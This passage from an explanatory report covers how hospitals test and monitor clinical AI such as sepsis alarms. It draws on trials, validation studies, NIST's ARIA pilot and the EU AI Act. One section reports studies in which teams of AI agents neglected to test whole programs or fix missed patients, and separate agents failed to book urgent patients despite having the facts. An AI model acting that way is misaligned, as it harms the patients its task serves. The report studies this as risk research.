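The developer knows things that the hospital cannot observe, such as how it labelled the training records. The hospital has to ask about these, and the contract should require the developer to answer and to give notice before it retrains the AI model.

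Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties, and a new intended purpose can count as such a modification. The hospital might therefore take on these duties if it extended an alarm built for infants born at 32 weeks or earlier to those born at 35 weeks. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

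### Does it become paperwork?

The best-known example of a safety case failing is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. The official review, published in 2009 by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind the people who write them to look for danger.

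Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but cite the Nimrod review as a warning. They acknowledge the critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. The review shows how badly one safety case failed, but not how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they have prevented.

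The AI examples support the same conclusion, with the same limitation. The Dutch city's fundamental rights assessment of its welfare tool lacked an error rate, and the STPA project that Thomas and Young audited fell far short of the later standard. In both cases, the documents looked like risk management, and outsiders had to read them closely to find what was missing.

A reviewer can look for signs that the risk analysis affected the system. In the sepsis case, the analysis led to a new message on the screen, and the drills showed that staff failed to restore the signal in 8 of 40 attempts. A hazard log deserves suspicion if it led to no change in design, staffing or launch date, or if every test in it passed. A reviewer can also check how many hazards were still open on the day of approval, which would have raised questions about the Nimrod.

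Under the EU's 2026 changes, deployers may refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it in the fundamental rights assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire, which may include an automated tool. This saves duplicated work, but it also makes it easier to fill in a form without examining the workplace. Whether the changes help or hurt will depend largely on the questions. A city can answer "Do you have human oversight?" by citing another document, but someone would have to open the files to answer "How many of last year's refusals did you recheck, and how many were wrong?"

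## Trials before deployment

When someone asks on a form how often clinicians miss infections, the figure has to come from a trial if the AI system is not yet live. A trial can measure only the links of a risk pathway that it includes. The table lists five kinds of trial, from least to most realistic, using the sepsis alarm as the example.

| Trial | Links it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
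| AI model alone, on recorded data | How often the AI model flags an infection | The live data feed and everyone who uses the alarm |
| Adversarial testing | Whether a bad input or a determined person can defeat the safeguards | How often that happens on a ward |
| Simulated work with users | Whether staff can work the controls, and how they respond to right and wrong output | Real patients, fatigue and consequences |
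| Silent trial | Detection on live data, gaps in the feed, alarms per shift, infections that clinicians miss unaided | Any response to the output |
| Limited live pilot | Every link, if it comes up often enough to count | Rare harms and slow changes in habits |

A more realistic trial can omit something that a less realistic one includes. A silent trial adds real patients but leaves out the users who take part in a simulation. A hospital that skips the simulation because it has planned a silent trial will go live without having watched anyone use the alarm.

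### The AI model alone, and under attack

Tests of the AI model alone are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six language models on 1,273 medical exam cases in three forms: a single question, a conversation with a simulated patient, and a conversation with a simulated patient whose thinking was biased. Each model's accuracy differed by at most six percentage points between the first two forms but fell markedly with the biased patients, although its medical knowledge was the same in all three. No people took part, so the study can't show how often real patients would mislead an AI model in this way.

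In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail. This is a good way to discover pathways to failure, and it also measures how often attacks succeed. That success rate depends on the testers' skill and doesn't measure how many people will attack the system or how often. A red team that fed old oxygen readings to the sepsis alarm would find the misleading blank screen within minutes, but would not learn how often probes slip.

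### Three levels of testing in ARIA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared several kinds of trial in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025) that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested on up to three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel.

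The tasks in NIST's ARIA pilot are harmless substitutes for more serious ones. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses a chatbot that gives away a plot twist to represent one that releases dangerous information. This lets NIST run the tests safely, but the results may not carry over, because a developer may guard dangerous information far more carefully than plot twists.

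Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, a tester entered a fixed script of three to eight prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own everyday purposes, such as planning a meal around their dietary needs. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025), and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

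NIST combined the results in a "measurement tree". Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe how it works. The leaves are individual answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher scores mean more risk. Moving up the tree, NIST averages the answers to each question, then the questions, then the annotators' and users' scores at each level of testing (with medians for some of the field data). At the top, it takes the highest of the three levels as the overall score. NIST published three example trees:

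| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel planner looked better in the scripted test than with ordinary users, while the meal planner looked much worse. No fixed correction could turn scripted scores into field scores, because the two planners' scores would need adjusting in opposite directions.

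Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users overlooked faults that annotators noticed, the AI model handles isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script did not resemble real use. We can partly check the first from the published scores, because annotators answered five of the same questions about the scripted and field dialogues. On those five questions, the travel planner's average rises from 0.72 to 2.13 and the meal planner's falls from 6.30 to 2.84. These averages exclude the users' opinions, so users overlooking faults cannot be the main explanation.

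The scripts are a more likely cause. The meal planner's eight prompts all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, first for a vegetarian, later with the request "the more raw, the better", and then for someone with coeliac disease. The travel script covered a single trip from a Maryland suburb to Baltimore. Field testers asked about their own meals and journeys. A risk model needs to reflect the mix of situations that users will bring. A short script is a poor guess at that mix and may be too hard or too easy.

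Taking the highest score at the top of the tree is cautious, but the result can then depend on the weakest data. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted test, where Greenberg and colleagues warn that high scores rest on small samples. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.16.

The pilot's user ratings came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and its example trees drew on annotations from only 196 sessions. The scores have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. In 111 of the 741 cases in one set of ratings, annotators could not decide whether the application had broken its rules.

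The scores also measure only the quality of a conversation, not the probability or size of any loss. The questionnaire included a question about how likely field testers were to prepare the recommended meal. Their answers are a first step towards estimating what users do after the conversation, but people often don't do what they say they will.

NIST has since turned to helping others run such tests. Its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own objectives. Neither amounts to official approval of a product, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA is not a certification programme. A hospital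 would benefit from writing test cases from its own ward, including the awkward ones, before it looks at anyone else's scores.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

ARIA's field testers judged answers but had no professional decisions to make. In a reliance experiment, professionals make decisions with AI advice, some of which is deliberately wrong. Researchers can then measure how wrong advice affects those decisions, which would be dangerous to test on patients.

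*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest of these. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
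|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A risk model that treated the radiologist as an independent check on the AI would be badly wrong here, even for the most experienced group. But the figures cannot be used directly in a risk model of a real clinic, because the AI's advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases. At that rate, the inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time. If only 5% of the advice were wrong and they behaved the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time. They might well behave differently, because people trust a tool more when it is seldom wrong, and could then find its few errors harder to catch. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show whether the readers would have done better without one.

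A simulated study of 223 health professionals included an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more probable, and that incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. If professionals were right half the time unaided, a tenfold rise in the odds would take them to 91%. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to verify, and that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help. In some cases, it increased trust in wrong advice.

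Professionals can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. A hospital that used the model's score to predict how its doctors would perform with it would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

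A trial's results also depend on who takes part. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A trial that recruits only specialists may therefore provide little evidence about how AI would affect a junior doctor on night duty.

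Most of these experiments use written cases or stored images, and mistakes harm nobody. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to ordinary work, since the AI makes suggestions while a physician questions a simulated patient, and it too found signs of overreliance.

The radiologists' results may also not apply to the newborn ward. The radiologists received a wrong suggestion, whereas the ward's most important pathway begins when the alarm fails to sound, and people may respond quite differently to a missing alarm. To measure this effect, a hospital could run simulated shifts in which some infants deteriorate without an alarm, and tell half of the staff that the alarm is on and the other half that it is off. The difference between the groups would estimate reliance directly.

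Simulated work can also expose simpler faults. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* reports a test with 22 intensive care nurses. They completed 90% of tasks overall, which met the goal, but only 45% managed to set the severity limit, because the button was hard to see. This problem would not have shown up in any accuracy test or in the overall completion rate alone.

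### When the users are other AI agents

Some systems pass work between AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Testing one agent at a time leaves out the links between them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which each group of nine agents had eight jobs. Finishing them all took at least six requests to one resource and at least two to another. The agents in a group either all saw the same random number or each saw a different one. The total number of requests to the first resource was nearly the same in both conditions (158 and 160 of 216), but with different numbers the choices within each group were more mixed and nine of the 24 groups finished every job, a result that could not have been predicted from the total.

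Two larger simulations show how groups can do harm that a single agent would avoid. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had two conflicting goals, to catch at least 95% of infections and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, and software that keeps to it must miss at least half of the infections.

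The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's software had an infection detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gaps were 36 and 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

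Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team had one part of the software to write. Teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's average advantage across the models from 24 points to 4. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and an AI model labelled them.

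Having agents review one another's work did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification. An STPA analyst might have reached the same remedy from the diagram, because it showed a controller for every part of the software but none for the hazard.

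*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that served different people with competing needs in four simulated settings. One was a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient and rebook the patient who lost it. The researchers compared a single coordinator for all callers with a separate agent for each caller, and counted a success only when both patients had an appointment.

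When callers revealed the facts over several calls, separate agents did worse with all five AI models tested. Success fell from 92.6% to 56.9% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 84.6% to 70.2% with Claude Opus 5. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap for GPT-5.6-sol narrowed to four percentage points, so scattered information explains most of its failure, but not Opus 5's. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed with scattered facts, at least one agent had every fact by the end, yet none of them booked the patient. Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message one another.

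The clinic's failures were also easy to reduce. The success rate of Opus 5's separate agents across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they were given firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on instructions that an operator can quickly change, so a trial of one configuration is weak evidence about another.

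Both studies used artificial tasks in which the goals or requests were designed to conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although no choice could satisfy both goals. The results are good evidence that a group's risk can differ from that of its individual agents, but they don't reliably indicate how large the difference would be in a real hospital. An organisation that plans to use several agents should test the whole group with the instructions and permissions it will have in deployment.

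### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI system runs on live data, but the people making decisions do not see its output. The Dutch sepsis alarm was in a silent trial when Rismani and colleagues analysed it. Patients receive their usual care, so a bad prediction cannot hurt them, and researchers can compare each prediction with what happened later.

Trials before deployment are worth running because performance in development is an unreliable guide to performance in use. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that AI systems, including commercial sepsis predictors, performed substantially worse across real hospitals than in development. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested an AI model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The trial exposed a problem before the model was used in patients' care: its AUC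 had fallen from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was obstructed and in the image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

On the newborn ward, a silent trial could replace several of the invented figures in the risk model. It would show how often probes slip, how many alarms a night shift would receive and whether the ward's limit of three a day is realistic. Slips and alarms are frequent, so a few weeks would be enough. The detection rate would take much longer to estimate because infections are so few. The St Louis test left it uncertain even after eleven months.

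A silent trial cannot measure the most important figure, the share of infections that clinicians miss because no alarm has sounded. Clinicians cannot see the alarm during the trial, so they cannot come to depend on it. For the same reason, the trial cannot show when staff would begin to ignore false alarms, though it can count them.

A silent trial can make reliance easier to measure later, though. In the ward, the share of infections that clinicians missed rose from 30% before the alarm to 50% of those without an alert. A silent trial can help separate how much of that rise comes from reliance and how much from harder cases. During the trial, researchers can count how many of the infections that the hidden alarm did not flag were also missed by clinicians. Suppose clinicians missed 35% of them. If that share rises to 50% once the alarm is visible, about 15 percentage points of the total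 rise are probably due to reliance and the other five to harder cases. A hospital that skips the silent trial cannot make this comparison later.

The detection rate also depends on when it is measured. Once staff can see the alarms, they will order more blood tests for infants who trigger one, and so find a larger share of the infections in that group than among the others. The AI model then appears to catch a larger share of all infections than it does. While the alarms are hidden, they cannot influence who gets tested.

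### Limited live pilots

In a live pilot, staff see the output, but only on a few beds or for a limited period. This is the first trial that can harm someone, because the whole pathway from a loose probe to a late treatment can now occur. The hospital needs safeguards that don't depend on the alarm, such as a rule that staff examine every infant on the usual schedule. It should also decide in advance what would end the pilot, much as the AI Act requires developers to set test thresholds beforehand.

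The main obstacle is that trials record too few cases. If the alarm cuts the share of missed infections from 30% to 22%, a trial would need about 470 infections with the alarm and 470 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by a standard calculation. A unit with as many infections as the one in St Louis would take about twenty years to record just the 470 with the alarm. A three-month pilot with no deaths is therefore very little evidence about the risk of death.

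The hospital can still learn a good deal about the earlier steps from the pilot. At three alarms a day, a month yields about 90. If staff respond promptly to 80% of those, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that a ward is overloaded. The pilot can also record how often the "no score" message appears and who answers it. Missed infections will be few, so the hospital should review every case to establish what the screen showed, who looked at it, and when someone first suspected sepsis. It should not wait for a statistically significant pattern, because more infants would come to harm in the meantime.

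The choice of beds and shifts can make a pilot's results look better than they would in normal use. Hospitals tend to begin with an enthusiastic team, on weekdays, with the developer available to help. A pilot that avoids short-staffed shifts leaves out most of the danger in the ward's risk model. If several wards will eventually use the alarm, the hospital can draw lots to decide which starts first, and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. Drawing lots keeps the hospital from picking its best team, and the comparison helps it avoid mistaking a mild season for an effect of the alarm.

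Reliance also takes time to develop. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions came before the first wrong one. On a ward, nurses and doctors may check everything for the first few weeks because the alarm is new, then stop once it has been right often enough. A short pilot would cover only the period when they are most careful. The hospital can partly allow for this by comparing the first month with the last. If staff examine infants who have no alert less often as the pilot goes on, the share of infections missed at the end is a better guide to the following year than the average for the whole pilot.

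## Studies of decision support in use

A hospital that is satisfied with its pilot can switch on the sepsis alarm for every bed. It can then test the risk model's predictions against everyday work, provided it wrote them down before launch, since almost any result can look unsurprising afterwards.

### Turning pathways into predictions

For each pathway, the hospital chooses something that software or staff can count, works out the expected range, and decides which results would show the risk model is wrong. The ranges below are invented and assume the ward has its "no score" message.

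| Pathway | What to count | Expected | Prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift: the readings that reach the AI model differ from those in the pilot | Monitored hours without a valid oxygen reading | 1% to 4% | Above 4% for two months running |
| False alarms wear staff out | Alarms per day | 1 to 3 | Above 3 or below 1, averaged over a month |
| Clinicians take silence as reassurance | Missed cases among infections without an alert | 40% to 60% | 9 or 10 of the first 10, or at most 1 |
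| Staff stop believing the alarm | Overrides: alarms that staff dismiss without examining the infant | 5% to 15% | Above 25% |
| Staff respond too late | Delay from alarm to examination | Under 30 minutes for 90% of alarms | Under 30 minutes for fewer than 80% |

A small count can differ widely from the expected rate by chance. If clinicians miss 60% of infections without an alert, the top of the expected range, they will miss at least eight of ten about 17% of the time and at least nine about 5% of the time. The eight misses in the ward's earlier review were therefore a good reason to revise the estimate, but they did not show that the range was wrong.

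A risk model's prediction can be wrong even if no one is harmed. If the ward lacks valid readings for 9% of monitored hours, the model is wrong about the data feed, even if every infant recovers. It is also wrong if the alarm sounds only once a week, because it predicted more frequent alarms. Staff may welcome so few alarms, but someone should check whether the software is still receiving data.

The hospital should check each step in a pathway, because errors in different steps can cancel out. The risk model predicts that the alarm will detect 68.6% of infections and that clinicians will miss 10% of those and 50% of the rest, so the ward would miss 22.6% overall. It would miss the same share if the alarm detected only 55% of infections and clinicians missed 10% of those and 38% of the rest. The overall figure would match the prediction, but the ward would depend far more than planned on clinicians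 noticing infections that the alarm had missed.

The studies below validate an AI model or a whole service, not a list of hazards written before launch. They still show which pathways have appeared in practice, and so what such a list should contain.

### Sepsis predictors in American hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis predictor in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others published a validation of the predictor covering 38,455 hospitalisations. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, the predictor had an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

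Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Part of the gap between that range and the 2021 team's result came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of that team says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. In this labelling pathway, a hospital buys a predictor that did well against a definition of sepsis its doctors do not use.

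A correct alert can also come too late to help. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first Epic predictor on 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan and varied which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
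| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before staff ordered any test or treatment that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the predictor was no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same share as among all patients. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could partly detect what doctors already suspected. The Dutch developers of the newborn alarm took care to avoid a similar flaw. An earlier cut-off also gives the predictor less data about each patient, which may explain some of the fall in performance. A hospital could watch for reliance on doctors' suspicions by counting how many alerts come before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

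Results also varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis combined three studies of the first predictor and found a pooled AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, so almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study that links performance to patient mix. The predictor did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

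Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the alarm threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases analysed.

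| Health system | Threshold needed (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Staff could see the alerts, so some of their later orders may have been responses to them, which would inflate the predictor's measured performance.

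The thresholds show how configuration can lead to missed cases. A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, even if the software worked as designed. The last column shows that missing data is another pathway. The predictor needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If these patients count as undetected, Michigan's detection rate falls from 60% to 42% and Emory's falls to 54%. An early warning may matter less for someone already septic on arrival, but a risk model that used 60% as the detection rate for all sepsis would be wrong.

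The measured alert burden depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model silently on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston, without adjusting it to local records. The model flagged 62% of sepsis cases in the eight hours before onset, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each true one. When the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, 4% of alerts were right, with 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The second count is closer to what staff experience, because they receive alerts throughout a patient's stay.

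Hospitals often reduce this burden, and the alarm fatigue it causes, by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, because an early false alarm could silence a later true one and lead to a missed case. The harm would depend on whether staff keep checking the patient after the first alert, which cannot be measured in a silent test. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore count the sepsis cases that begin during a mute.

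Both studies defined a sepsis case partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, so patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated were counted as not having it. These missed cases are the worst outcomes for a risk model, and finding them requires reading the records of patients who died or deteriorated without a diagnosis.

### When cost stands in for illness

Labels can also hide harm to one group of patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

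Cost is a poor substitute for need when people have unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000 a year while the other costs $9,000. A perfectly accurate forecast of cost would give the first patient lower priority. Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial disparity of this kind. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, as measured by signs of uncontrolled illness. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

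None of the five counts in the ward's table would have exposed this pathway, because the data could be complete, the number of referrals could be steady, and staff could follow every recommendation promptly. Testing the algorithm against actual costs would not help, because it predicted them well. The hospital would have to predict that patients with the same score are equally ill, whatever their group, and then check a direct measure of illness such as blood pressure. The prediction fails if one group is clearly sicker at the same score.

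### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reviews clinicians' notes with a language model during each visit. A green tick means the tool has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but may ignore the advice.

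Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts they would have seen. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which made the language model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

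These results come from the second part of the rollout. The first month went much less well:

| Measure | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% interval) | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Reduction in treatment errors (95% interval) | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |
| Visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, with the tool | 35% to 40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
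| The same in shadow mode | 35% to 40% at the start | About 40% |

At first, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians who did not see them, which was an early sign of a problem. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had slowed down as more people used it at once, so its advice arrived after the clinician had made a decision. Testing before launch had not revealed this. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues.

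The language model stayed the same throughout, so these changes are the most likely reason for the larger effect. But Penda made several of them at around the same time, and the intervals for the two periods overlap, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. Clinicians improved on average, but some did not. Those who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest they had generally disengaged.

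The ratings also suggest a risk of false reassurance. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Errors were less common after a green verdict, but a clinician who took green as an all-clear would still often have been wrong. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians who saw a blank screen were waiting in case an alert was still on its way. The tick removed that uncertainty, but it could also encourage too much trust.

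Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to better health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 Penda clinics, with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

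One explanation is that most errors do not lead to treatment failure. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits conducted without the tool, but treatment failed for only about one in fifty patients in the trial. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The physicians also judged care from written notes, which the tool helps to improve, so some of the benefit may be only in the notes. The implementation also differed, because the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

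The trial also shows why a hospital should not judge an alarm by overrides alone. The hospital has to count good advice that clinicians reject separately from bad advice that they accept. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases. A low override rate can also mean that clinicians are accepting bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier review by many of the same researchers, found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records from 2024, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

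### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once people act on a prediction, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that an AI model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk.

In an invented example, an AI model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death and another 100 a 10% risk. Both figures are correct if everyone receives the usual treatment. One hospital decides that treating the high-risk group is futile and stops, and 60 of them die. Another gives that group extra treatment, and 15 die.

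| Use of the prediction | Deaths in high-risk group | Deaths in low-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; everyone receives the usual treatment | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Hospital withholds treatment from high-risk patients | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.77 |
| Hospital gives high-risk patients extra treatment | 15 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.56 |

The AUC rises at the hospital where 20 more patients die and falls at the one where 25 fewer die. A safety team that monitored only the AUC would rate the wrong hospital as the better one. Retraining on data from the first hospital could make things worse, because the AI model would then predict a 60% chance of death for high-risk patients, and its forecasts would look accurate for as long as the hospital withheld treatment.

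Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, can also mislead. In both hospitals, the 40% forecast stops matching the death rate. If it had still matched, using the forecast would not have changed the outcome. The 2023 paper proves more generally that an AI model well calibrated both before and after launch has been useless for making decisions. Poor calibration after launch therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether patients benefited.

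To judge a tool's effect, a hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients without it. Penda's shadow mode lets researchers compare visits in which the clinician saw the tool's verdict with visits in which the tool gave the same verdict but the clinician did not see it. A silent trial provides a baseline from before launch, although staffing and patients may change afterwards.

Without random assignment, even a large study can be hard to interpret. The septic shock review describes a study of another sepsis alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not, after adjustment for other differences. This fits a delay-to-action pathway, in which a correct alert fails to prevent harm because clinicians respond too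 late. But clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients also receive better care in other ways. Hospitals could test whether faster responses themselves lower mortality by randomly assigning some alerts to a dedicated nurse and comparing the results.

### How many uses without harm are enough

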